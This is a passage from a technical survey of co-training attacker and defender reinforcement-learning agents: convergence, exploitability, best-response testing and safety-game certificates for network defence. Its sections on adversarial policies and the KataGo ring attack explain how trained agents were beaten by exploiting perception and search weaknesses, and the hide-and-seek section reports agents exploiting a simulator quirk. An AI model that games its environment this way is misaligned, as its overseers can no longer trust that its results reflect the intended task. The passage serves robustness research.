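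The proof uses two facts. The first is that a cloud of starting points changes shape as it moves but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a point. Volume here is measured in terms of how far each action's accumulated payoff is ahead of the others'. The second is that a conserved quantity like the one above keeps every path within bounds. Poincaré proved in 1890 that paths with both properties must keep returning close to where they started.

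The theorem assumes continuous time. With fixed-size steps, the same rules make the players spiral slowly outward instead of circling, because each step follows a tangent to the loop and lands slightly outside it. In games whose equilibria leave some actions unused, the players drop those actions and cycle among the rest. They settle on a single pair of policies only if the game has just one equilibrium and it involves no randomness. The "magnet" in magnetic mirror descent, described earlier, stops the cycling because it breaks the conservation law.

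Average policies do better under these rules than in alternating training. In a two-player zero-sum game they approach an equilibrium, as they do on the two servers. The guarantee is much weaker in games that are not zero-sum, such as network games where repairs lower the defender's payoff without raising the attacker's. In these games, average play approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, where no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that such play can consist entirely of dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

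### Waiting for the next strategy

Agents can also stop finding anything new for a long time and then start again. The best-known case is in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI used PPO to train agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps, which they can push and lock in place. At each step, the hiders receive 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

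| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
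| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last strategy, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But 270 million episodes later, the seekers learned to ride boxes, which works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on the box it is holding. The boxes, ramps and rules were the same at 380 million episodes as at 110 million, and the seekers needed all that time to discover the move. Someone who had doubled the length of the run as a precaution after seeing the ramp defence would still have stopped too soon, and would have concluded that hiders with enough boxes can secure the area.

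The training set-up also affects how many strategies appear. The main experiments updated the policies on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. Runs with batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more episodes to reach the ramp defence, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it. Fewer of the six stages appeared when the starting layouts varied less. A laboratory with a smaller budget could therefore run the same game, see the same kind of plateau, and find a different final strategy.

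Rewards did not reliably reflect these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by recording how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

### Both sides improve and the score stays flat

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species seem to go extinct at a steady rate, however long their lineage has been adapting, because their competitors, predators and prey adapt as well. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Learning agents have the same problem. If an attacker finds a second way into the network and the defender learns to watch it, the share of clean machines can stay at 70% even though both agents have changed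 their behaviour.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, conclude that plots of success against current opponents are "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress, because the opponents differ from point to point. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that reward doesn't show whether agents are improving at the same pace or have stagnated.

A training curve can be flat while the attacker and defender are both still improving, which can mislead someone who wants to measure a network. The height of the flat line then depends partly on how fast each side learns. It will move as soon as one side runs out of things to discover, and the curve doesn't show when that will happen.

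### One side stops learning

A contest can also stop changing because one side is winning everything. Researchers who evolve populations against each other call this disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock showed it in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), using a game so simple that they could measure each player's true quality. Two populations of 25 players compete. Each player is a string of 100 digits, all zeros at the start, and the string with more ones wins. When mutation rewrites a digit, it writes a one 75% of the time in one population and 50% of the time in the other.

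In a typical run, the favoured population pulled so far ahead that it won every contest, first between generations 150 and 175 and again between generations 250 and 500. Every player in a population then had the same score, so selection had no effect. Mutation moved the two populations back toward 75% and 50% ones, which made the winners worse even while their score was perfect.

To prevent such collapses, Cartlidge and Bullock gave the highest fitness in the favoured population to players that won three quarters as often as its best member, rather than to the best member itself. When they repeated the run with the same seed and made this change at generation 250, the second collapse did not occur.

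Reinforcement learning can fail in much the same way. If an attacker loses every episode whatever it tries, it can't learn anything from the outcome. The only feedback left is the small penalties for its actions, and it can learn to reduce those while still losing.

A weak opponent can also leave the winning side with little to learn. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained a team of four defenders against an attacker that designs enemy units and sends them down a ten-lane board. After 500 episodes of co-training, the defenders spread out to cover several threats in 92.6% of episodes, and the attacker sent units down opposite sides of the board in 94.0%. Agents trained against random opponents scored better but used these tactics far less often. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps per episode, compared with 83 for the co-trained defenders, but spread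 out in only 13.2% of episodes. An attacker trained against random defenders won in 14 steps on average and attacked from both sides in 13.7% of episodes, though this figure probably exaggerates the difference because such short episodes leave little time for tactics.

### Strong defence or failed attacker?

This ambiguity affects *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025), a study of network defence that trained an attacker and a defender on a simulated host with 10 to 15 ports, three to seven of them vulnerable. To break in, the attacker must send at least 300 requests to a vulnerable port from the same IP address. It can change its address to avoid detection, but this restarts the count. The defender can limit traffic from an address or to a port, set traps, close ports or wait. The attacker gains 100 points for breaking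 in and loses 80 for triggering a trap. The game is zero-sum by design, and both agents use forms of Q-learning.

The defender's average reward stayed around 30 to 40 points, and the attacker hardly ever won under the standard settings. Shahid and colleagues describe this as defender dominance over 50,000 episodes, although their table of settings lists 20,000. The reward curves look the same whether the defences are strong or the attacker never learned to attack. Plotting both agents' rewards adds no information, because in a zero-sum game each agent's reward is the negative of the other's.

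The attacker may have stopped exploring too early. It explores by taking random actions, and the share of actions chosen at random shrinks by 0.5% per episode until it reaches 5%. The defender's reward peaked near 60,000 points within the first 200 episodes, when more than a third of the attacker's actions were still random. The share reached its minimum by about episode 600, with at least 97% of training still to come. An attacker that had not completed a break-in by then had received almost nothing but penalties: 0.125 points for a scan, 0.25 for an exploit attempt, 8 for a change of address, and occasionally 80 for a trap. Based on those rewards, endless scanning would look like the best policy available.

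The attacker could learn in some versions of the game, since it succeeded more often when Shahid and colleagues removed the traps. It succeeded less often when they raised the minimum from 300 requests to 400, and they report that the rarer rewards also slowed its learning. Rewarding partial progress reduced this problem. The lower success rate at 400 requests therefore reflects both a harder target and a less skilled attacker, and only the harder target is a fact about the system.

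Shahid and colleagues' curves are not evidence that the simulated host is easy to defend, because they don't report two experiments that would have helped to rule out other explanations. One would train a new attacker against the finished defender, held fixed. The other would run the trained attacker with no defender, a test that exposed the broken attacker in Kunz and colleagues' experiment.

### When longer training makes a defender worse

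Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) asked in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* whether a defender should train against an attacker who knows everything. A ransomware attacker wins by controlling more than 80% of the network's 50 machines, and the defender wins by removing the attacker or holding out until the end of the episode. In the setting that is optimistic for the defender, the attacker sees only the machines it controls and their neighbours. In the pessimistic setting, it sees everything the defender sees. The attacker and defender learn at the same time, each with its own copy of PPO.

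In the optimistic setting, the defender's reward began high, fell as the attacker learned, and then recovered. Both agents' rewards levelled off around epoch 3,000. In the pessimistic setting, the attacker soon overcame the defender, whose reward never recovered and settled just below zero. Galinkin and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, in which the defender keeps its losses small and has stopped looking for a way to win. The reward design may have encouraged this, because the penalty for losing shrank as the defender came closer to winning, so a defender could keep improving its score without winning more often.

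Galinkin and colleagues then tested each trained defender for 500 episodes in both settings. The optimistic defender did better on average in both, even against the all-seeing attacker, which it had never faced in training. This is strong evidence that the pessimistic pair had not reached an equilibrium, because PPO training under different conditions had produced a better policy against the same attacker.

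After runs of up to 10,000 epochs, the pessimistic defender did even worse in evaluation than after 3,000. This rules out the assumption that a poor plateau only needs more training time. It does not show a plateau that later collapsed, because the curves that levelled off near epoch 3,000 were the optimistic defender's, and no such decline is reported for it.

The study's main result is that preparing for the worst case makes a defender perform worse. Some of this effect is plausibly real. The pessimistic defender spent 42% of its actions on restoring machines, the option with the largest penalty, compared with 33% for the optimistic one. Restoring that often is an overreaction against a less informed attacker. But preparing for the all-seeing attacker can't explain the pessimistic defender's poor results against that same attacker. Those results come from training that settled on a poor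 strategy, and Galinkin and colleagues acknowledge this when they list poor convergence among the drawbacks of pessimism.

A test against a scripted attacker would have missed the problem. Both defenders did well against one that neither had trained with.

### Telling these cases apart

A useful way to check whether training has settled is to save both agents at regular intervals and play the latest version of each against old versions of the other. In the two-server example, the defender at the end of the loop in the table guards A 39% of the time and loses 0.75 per attack to the current attacker. It loses only 0.45 to the attacker from one row earlier, which hardly ever hits A, and this looks like progress. But it loses 1.26 to the attacker from two rows before that, which hits A 61% of the time. A defender that has become better against recent opponents but worse against older ones is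 probably cycling through strategies.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller plotted this check as a grid in which the shade of each square shows how well the best player of one generation does against the best opponent of an earlier one. Steady progress should produce a smooth change of shade, and regular cycling should produce diagonal stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 published plots, of which eight showed smooth progress, four were nearly uniform and none had stripes. The other ten looked like tartan, with an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles.

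Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players for rock-paper-scissors and found that both irregular cycling and random drift produce tartan, which some researchers had taken as a sign of cycling. They recommend adding records specific to the game. In one run, they marked every generation in which the best player of one population mostly chose paper or the best player of the other mostly chose rock, and this made a cycle of about 40 generations obvious.

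Replays also cover only the strategies that a run has already produced. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore separates progress against past opponents from progress against all possible opponents, and estimates the latter by testing against opponents from independent runs. It compared four algorithms on simulated predator and prey robots, with ten runs each. Only one algorithm produced final robots that did steadily better against older opponents across the whole run. For two of the others, this pattern held only over the last four of ten phases. Even the best algorithm produced a generally capable predator that spun harmlessly on the spot whenever one particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

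Restarting one side goes further, because the new opponent can look for this kind of weakness. The researcher freezes the defender and trains a fresh attacker against it from a random start. If the fresh attacker does clearly better than the old one, the old attacker had stopped short of a best response. If it does no better, the defender may be good, or the fresh attacker may have got stuck where the old one did. The second explanation is a serious possibility in a game like Shahid and colleagues', where the first reward comes after 300 requests. The researcher can make it less likely by starting the new attacker against a weak defender, or by rewarding partial progress at first and removing that reward later.

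Tracking the policies themselves takes little work. At each saved point, the researcher can record the probabilities that each agent assigns to its actions in a fixed set of situations. On the two servers, this would show the defender swinging between 39% and 96% while the smoothed loss stayed flat. In larger games, the researcher can count what the agents do, such as how many boxes they lock in hide-and-seek or what share of their actions restore machines. Plotting the learning rate and the amount of exploration next to these records also helps. If a policy stops changing just as either the rate or the exploration reaches its minimum, the schedule may have stopped it.

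Training for longer can show that a run had not settled, but it can't show that one has. In hide-and-seek, 270 million episodes passed without a new strategy before another one appeared. More training can also make an agent worse, so a longer run is most informative if the researcher evaluates the versions saved along the way, not only the last one, against the same set of opponents.

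## How far settled policies are from an equilibrium

To test whether two settled policies are near an equilibrium, a researcher can freeze one agent, find the best response to it, and measure how much better that response scores than the other agent's settled policy. In a zero-sum game, doing this for both agents also gives upper and lower bounds on the game's value, even if the agents are far from an equilibrium.

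### Bracketing the value

Let $u(x,y)$ be the defender's expected loss when the defender uses policy $x$ and the attacker uses policy $y$, and let $v$ be the value of the game. For any pair of policies,

$$\min_{x'} u(x',y)\;\le\; v\;\le\;\max_{y'} u(x,y').$$

The upper limit is the loss that the best attacker inflicts on the settled defender. It is at least $v$, because no defender can guarantee a loss below $v$. The lower limit is the loss that the settled attacker inflicts on the best defender. It is at most $v$, because no attacker can guarantee a loss above $v$. The observed loss $u(x,y)$ lies between these limits, since a best response does at least as well as the agent it replaces.

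Suppose that training on the two servers ends with a defender that guards A 60% of the time and an attacker that hits A 30% of the time. The observed loss per attack is

$$0.3\times 0.4\times 3 \;+\; 0.7\times 0.6\times 1 \;=\; 0.36+0.42 \;=\; 0.78.$$

This is only 4% above the true value of 0.75, but the defender can still be exploited. It leaves A open 40% of the time, so an attacker that always hits A gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per attack. A defender that always guards A loses only 0.7 to the settled attacker. From these two results, the researcher can conclude only that the value lies between 0.7 and 1.2.

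The defender's exploitability is 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45 and the attacker's is 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05. Researchers call the sum of the two NashConv, and it equals the width of the bracket:

$$\text{NashConv}(x,y)=\max_{y'}u(x,y')-\min_{x'}u(x',y)=1.2-0.7=0.5.$$

The value $v$ cancels out of the sum, so we don't need to find it, which Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* is generally as hard as solving the game. NashConv is also the total the two agents could gain by switching policies. Here the attacker could gain 0.42 and the defender 0.08, compared with the observed 0.78. NashConv is zero only at an equilibrium.

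Papers define exploitability differently, so the definition is worth checking before comparing their numbers. Timbers et al. and Rudolph et al. divide NashConv by two, which gives 0.25 for this pair. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) takes the larger of the two gains from switching, which gives 0.42.

If the bracket is narrow, the observed loss must be close to the value, because both lie inside it. But the bracket can be wide even when the observed loss equals the value. For example, every defender loses 0.75 against an attacker at its equilibrium policy, including a defender that always guards B and would lose 3 to an attacker that always hits A.

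The same thing happens in bigger games. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play for 512 rounds on a version of tic-tac-toe in which players don't see each other's moves and lose their turn if they pick an occupied square. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The resulting policies scored 0.543 against each other, close to the game's true value of 0.550, but their exploitability was 0.29, about forty times the error in the score.

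The two ends of the bracket can come from different moments in training. On the closed loop described earlier, the agents circle the equilibrium and never reach it. But at one point the defender guards A 75% of the time, which gives an upper limit of 0.75, and at another the attacker hits A 25% of the time, which gives a lower limit of 0.75. A researcher who had saved both policies would know the value exactly. In general, a researcher can combine the lowest upper limit from any saved defender with the highest lower limit from any saved attacker, even if the two policies come from different runs.

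This bracketing doesn't work in general-sum games, which have no single value. NashConv still measures how far a pair of policies is from some equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be a bad one. In Nash's example, both players receive 1 if they both choose their first strategy and nothing if they both choose their second, yet NashConv is zero in both cases.

### Exact measurements

Calculating an exact best response means working through every situation that a player could face. For the comparison of algorithms described earlier, Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in 30 to 90 seconds for games with 6 to 27 million such situations. They tested each algorithm with 50 random settings per game, using three seeds for each setting. They then ran the five best settings again with ten new seeds, because a setting can rank among the best of 50 partly by luck.

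The scale runs from 0, an equilibrium, to 1, where a best-responding opponent wins every game from either side. Even PPO and its relatives, which did best, did not reach an equilibrium. In a check against earlier results, magnetic mirror descent ended at about 0.14 in one tic-tac-toe variant and 0.20 in a small connection game called dark hex. If no game is drawn, 0.20 means the best opponent wins 60% of the time. A solver that stores every situation in a table reached about 0.001 or lower in all four board games.

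PSRO did far worse. In each of the four board games, half of its settings ended at 0.98 or higher, and even the best tenth got down to between 0.72 and 0.80. Training each best response for about twenty times as many episodes made the results worse, probably because fewer rounds then fit into the budget.

Exploitability also depended heavily on the size of PPO's bonus for random behaviour. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results. Popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01, since most of their users train a single agent, which has less need to be unpredictable. These results come from board games, and the best range for a network simulator may differ. Still, training both sides with default PPO settings in a security study will probably produce policies that are more exploitable than they need to be.

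### When the best response has to be learned

Network simulators are usually too large for researchers to calculate an attacker's best response exactly, so they instead train a new attacker against the frozen defender. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that, in PSRO, this kind of training is not guaranteed to find a good best response, especially in complex tasks.

A trained attacker gives a lower bound on the defender's weakness. If the attacker takes 1.2 per attack, the defender can lose at least that much. The failure of trained attackers does not prove that a defender is robust, because the result depends on those attackers and the effort that went into them.

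When a trained policy falls short of a true best response, the bracket also looks narrower than it is and may no longer contain the value. Suppose the new attacker on the two servers gets stuck always hitting B. It gains 0.6 against the defender that guards A 60% of the time, so the researcher records 0.6 as the upper limit on a value that is really 0.75.

Two checks catch this failure. The new attacker should do at least as well as the one it replaced, which took 0.78, because it could have copied that attacker. The upper limit should also not be below the lower limit, which is 0.7 here. Neither check catches an attacker that improves a little and then stops.

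Timbers and colleagues measured how much a trained best response misses, using policies whose true exploitability they could calculate. Their method combines a neural network with a tree search that has access to the opponent's policy. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, it found between 86% and 99.6% of the true NashConv. They also tried it on three very simple strategies in a large version of Texas hold'em, next to an older search method built on poker knowledge:

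| Strategy under test | Share found by trained best response | Share found by poker-specific search |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Play at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the weakness in one strategy, a different one for each method. Both results are lower bounds, so a tester can run both methods and keep the larger result, which here finds at least 98.9% of the weakness in every case. Using two dissimilar attackers may be more useful than giving one attacker twice the training.

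In chess, the trained attacker beat an early version of a program that had learned by self-play, but it failed against versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against these versions and so had nothing to learn from. The program could beat the conventional chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at higher levels, so better opponents existed.

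Playing the defender against a strong opponent is not a good substitute for finding a best response to it. Timbers and colleagues trained a poker agent with a standard algorithm for 100,000 episodes, and it ended up slightly more exploitable than random play. An opponent very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a best response could have won from this agent, because equilibrium policies are safe but aren't tailored to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

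For a network study, this suggests training several new attackers from different starting points, preferably with different algorithms, and testing every old attacker as well. The attackers should have memory, since a defender's habits may show only over time. The strongest attacker should then play fresh episodes, for the same reason that Rudolph and colleagues used fresh seeds. New defenders should be trained and tested in the same way against the frozen attacker, because without them there is no lower limit on the value. Reporting the training budget lets readers judge how much a failed attack means.

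### Winning without playing well

The best-known demonstration that settled policies can be far from an equilibrium comes from simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked agents that other researchers had trained in pairs, each against random old versions of its opponent, a method similar to fictitious play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The blocker trained alongside the runner won 47% of games.

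Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it with PPO. The blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The blocker had trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the agents under attack.

If the original pair had been at an equilibrium, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games against this runner. But the blocker could have gained at least 39 percentage points by switching to a different policy. Gleave and colleagues also conclude that the two agents were not in a global equilibrium.

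The runner's mistake was in how it reacted to what it saw. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the new blocker, although it did worse against the normal one. The attack was less successful in other games. In sumo wrestling, where lying down loses immediately, the attacker found a kneeling position that worked against one opponent, but it did worse than an ordinary wrestler against two others. The attack mostly failed with four-legged robots, which give the attacker fewer joints to pose.

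Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the improved runner and found blockers that won at least as often as before, this time by tripping the runner.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not very good at their games, and stronger agents might have fewer weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing itself and plays far better than any human. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search, and its strength depends on how many positions the search visits.

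The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. With 0.13% as much training as KataGo, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

A second attack got around that defence, which had looked complete. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before. The attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting well beyond human strength, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker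 plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After more training against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

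Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence after it had run for longer, along with two others. One repeated the cycle of attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They trained new attackers against each:

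| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (different attacker) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
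| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers use some version of the ring. The exception, in the top row, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Human players can easily deal with the variations once they know the idea, but the programs that learned to stop one version still lost to the next.

The nine-round experiment is the closest to ordinary co-training. It would have passed the replay test described earlier because, with moderate search, each new defender beat all earlier attackers and each new attacker generally beat all earlier defenders. Yet a new attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training as that defender.

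The experiment also shows that a defender can seem robust because the attacker trained against it is weak. The defenders from rounds five, six and eight seemed relatively robust because the attackers trained against them won few games. The last attacker, which trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders were no more robust than the final one and that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

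The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker hardly ever won at 4,096 visits, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. In a game like Go, the difficulty of attacking a policy is more informative than its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. The programs differ in how hard it is to find a winning line. In network games, rewards usually come in degrees, such as the share of machines that are clean, so the size of the loss is also informative.

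All of these attackers could play a frozen copy of their target as often as they liked, and the Go attackers could also query its network. A real intruder can rarely practise on a company's defence system like this, so these results may overstate the chance that someone will find a weakness. But the pair is not at an equilibrium if the weakness exists, even if no real attacker ever finds it, so a researcher can't assume that the settled score is the value of the game.

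### Equilibria within a list of policies

Lanier and colleagues study the problem directly for network defence in a September 2026 paper. They start from PSRO, where each entry in the table of results requires many simulator runs, so filling the table becomes the main computational burden as the lists grow. Their method simulates the entries that seem to matter most and predicts the rest with a small set of neural networks.

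Wrong predictions could lead to a bad equilibrium, but an older result bounds how bad it can be. If no entry in the payoff table is off by more than $\tau$, neither player can gain more than $2\tau$ by switching policies. Lanier and colleagues prove a sharper bound that weights each error by how often the opponent plays the policy it involves. For example, if the attacker's mix never uses a policy, errors in the defender's predicted payoffs against that policy can't give the defender a reason to switch.

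It is therefore enough to simulate every defender against the attackers in the mix, and every attacker against the defenders in the mix. With $n_D$ and $n_A$ policies on the lists, of which $s_D$ and $s_A$ are in the mixes, that makes

$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A$$

entries. For lists of 21 policies with two in each mix, this is 80 of 441 entries. With twelve in each mix it is 360, and the method saves little.

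Lanier and colleagues tested the method on artificial games whose full payoff tables they knew, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. Each experiment ran twelve rounds of PSRO with 16 seeds. In the easier game, the method ended with an exploitability of 0.024, compared with 0.113 for choosing entries at random and 0.036 for simulating every entry. Full simulation took three times as many simulator episodes as the method, and the difference in exploitability between the two was not statistically significant. In a harder game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, full simulation did better, ending at 0.045 compared with 0.082 for the method.

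Researchers can also calculate an upper bound on exploitability from the simulated entries alone, by assuming that every missing entry would give the player the highest possible payoff. Training an attacker can't provide this kind of guarantee, but the bound covers only the policies on the lists.

That restriction matters most for the two network simulators, CyGym and a new one whose machines are language-model agents, where Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability within fixed lists of six and seven policies per side. Their method found the least exploitable mixes with the fewest simulations, which is good evidence that it saves computing. But we can't tell from these results how the defenders would do against a newly trained attacker.

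In the second round of the double oracle example, exploitability within the lists was zero, but the attack on A, which was not on the attacker's list, would have taken 3 every time.

### Worst cases that were not the worst

In the two-server game, an agent that can't improve by changing its probabilities slightly can't improve by changing them a lot either, because the expected loss is linear in each agent's own probabilities. The loss is not linear in a neural network's weights, so small changes may all make the network worse even though a very different set of weights would be much better. Two networks can therefore settle at a local solution, where neither gains from a small change. A new attacker trained from random weights may find a better strategy that the settled attacker could not reach.

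Kazari and Dán give this as one reason why training against a single worst-case adversary falls short in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (2026). They study teams in which an adversary may take over one member without the others knowing which member it is or what the adversary wants. The usual approach trains the team alongside an adversary that minimises the team's reward, in the hope of making the worst-case reward as high as possible.

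Kazari and Dán instead sort adversaries by the damage they do to a fixed reference team. If that team earns $V_{\max}$ without an adversary, $V_{\min}$ against the most damaging one, and $V$ against the adversary in question, the severity is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

Kazari and Dán divide the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal bands and train the team against the worst adversary they can find in each. The team also learns to estimate which kind of adversary it is facing and adapts its play. They acknowledge that the search can still get stuck, but four searches in different regions are less likely than one to miss everything important.

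They tested their team and several others against ten adversaries in four simulated environments. The table gives win rates for three teams in a StarCraft battle with five units on the team's side. Generalized Maxmin and RAP are earlier methods of training against adversaries.

| Adversary | Kazari and Dán's team | Generalized Maxmin | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| From Generalized Maxmin's training | 50% | 64% | 47% |
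| From RAP's training | 51% | 1% | 58% |
| Third severity band | 60% | 0% | 9% |
| Fourth severity band | 70% | 5% | 8% |

The team trained with Generalized Maxmin won 64% of battles against its own adversary, which was supposed to be close to the worst it could meet, but none against an adversary trained against a different team. The adversaries minimise a reward that differs slightly from the win rate, so small differences in win rate may mean little. That mismatch is unlikely to explain a fall from 64% to 0%, so the team's own adversary had settled far from a best response.

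Training against varied adversaries was not enough to prepare a team for unfamiliar ones. Kazari and Dán trained a team against four fixed adversaries, chosen to differ in how much damage they did and how easy they were to detect. That team won 14% of battles against one of the unfamiliar adversaries, compared with 52% for the team trained with their full method.

Their own team has a milder form of the same weakness. In three of the four environments, it scored lowest against an adversary trained with another method, rather than against one of the four it had trained with. In the StarCraft battle, it won at least 55% of the time against its own four adversaries and 38% against one trained with EIR-MAPPO. Adding borrowed adversaries to a best-response test takes little extra compute because they are already trained, and in this study they often did more damage than the adversary a team had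 trained with.

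## What a settled contest says about defensibility

When two learners reach an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, their average payoff is the value of the game. The network's owner may want to know something else, such as whether any defence can permanently keep an intruder off the most important machine. For a small network, a researcher can compute the answer to that yes-or-no question without training any agents.

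On the two servers, the answers differ. Suppose the owner requires that server A never falls. A defence that meets this requirement exists, because the defender can always guard A. A proof that such a defence exists, or that none does, is a certificate. But a defender that always guards A loses 1 per attack to an attacker that always hits B, so the requirement raises the value of the game from 3/4 to 1. Two learners may settle at a different average loss. If the attacker makes one move in ten at random, it wastes 5% of its attacks on A, and the average loss is 0.95. This average result for two particular learners is an operating point.

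Hsain and Almuhammadi worked out a certificate and an operating point for five versions of their five-machine network. A safe defence exists in all five, but the trained defender keeps anywhere from 22.7% to 80.7% of the machines clean, depending on the version.

### Computing whether a defence exists

The network consists of an internet-facing gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server, with six one-way links between them. The forgotten VPN link leads from the gateway straight to the workstation. Each machine is clean, compromised, detected (compromised, and the defender knows it), isolated or destroyed. The attacker starts in control of the gateway and can spread along links and destroy machines. The defender can monitor a machine to reveal a hidden compromise, isolate the machine, or return it to a clean state.

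The defender must ensure that the attacker never holds or destroys the database and the backup server at the same time, and that at least three machines stay active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed. The attacker may use the destroy action at most twice per intrusion, and attempts that have no effect count toward that limit.

In a short sample play, the attacker takes the VPN link to the workstation, and the defender monitors the workstation and detects the intrusion. The attacker then spreads to the database, and the defender isolates the database. An isolated machine doesn't count as lost, so the attacker briefly holds one critical machine but never both, and the requirement is still met.

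To analyse every possible play at once, Hsain and Almuhammadi list all positions of the game. A position records the status of the five machines, whose turn it is, how the defender stands with its requirement, and how many destructions the attacker has used:

$$5^5 \times 2 \times 6 \times 4 = 150{,}000.$$

The factor of 6 is the three possibilities for the critical machines (none, one or both lost) times the two for whether enough machines are active. The factor of 4 comes from counting destructions as zero, one, two or too many.

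This is a safety game, in which one player wins by staying out of a set of unsafe positions forever. The solution works backward from the unsafe positions:

1. Mark every position in which the defender has already broken its requirement.
2. Mark every position in which it is the attacker's turn and at least one permitted move leads to a marked position. For example, three machines are active, and the attacker controls one of them and has a destruction left.
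3. Mark every position in which it is the defender's turn and all of its moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

Four of the six combinations in the defender's record break the requirement, so the first step marks 100,000 positions. The next three rounds add 23,230, 2,400 and 640. The 23,730 positions left unmarked, 15.8% of the total, are the winning region. The defender can meet its requirement forever from any of them, whatever the attacker does within its limit. The starting position is one of them, so the network passes.

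Had the algorithm marked the starting position, that would have proved that no defence works. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the theorem behind this.

From every position of such a game, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy. Training can't show that a player has no winning strategy. Hsain and Almuhammadi point out that you can't tell from a failed run whether the reward was bad, the training was too short or the task was impossible. Their example of an impossible task is keeping every machine clean at all times, which the defender fails before the first move because the attacker starts on the gateway.

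The algorithm handles the attacker's limit differently from the defender's requirement. It deletes any attacker move that would exceed the limit. Marking a third destruction as unsafe instead would have been a mistake, because the attacker could always choose to carry one out, and the unsafe marking would then spread to the whole game. Hsain and Almuhammadi also prove that tightening the attacker's limit never shrinks the winning region.

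The 15.8% is the share of the 150,000 positions that lie in the region, not the chance of a successful defence. Some of those positions never occur in play, such as one that records a critical machine as lost while both are clean. Encoding the same game differently would give a different percentage. The certificate depends only on whether the starting position is in the region.

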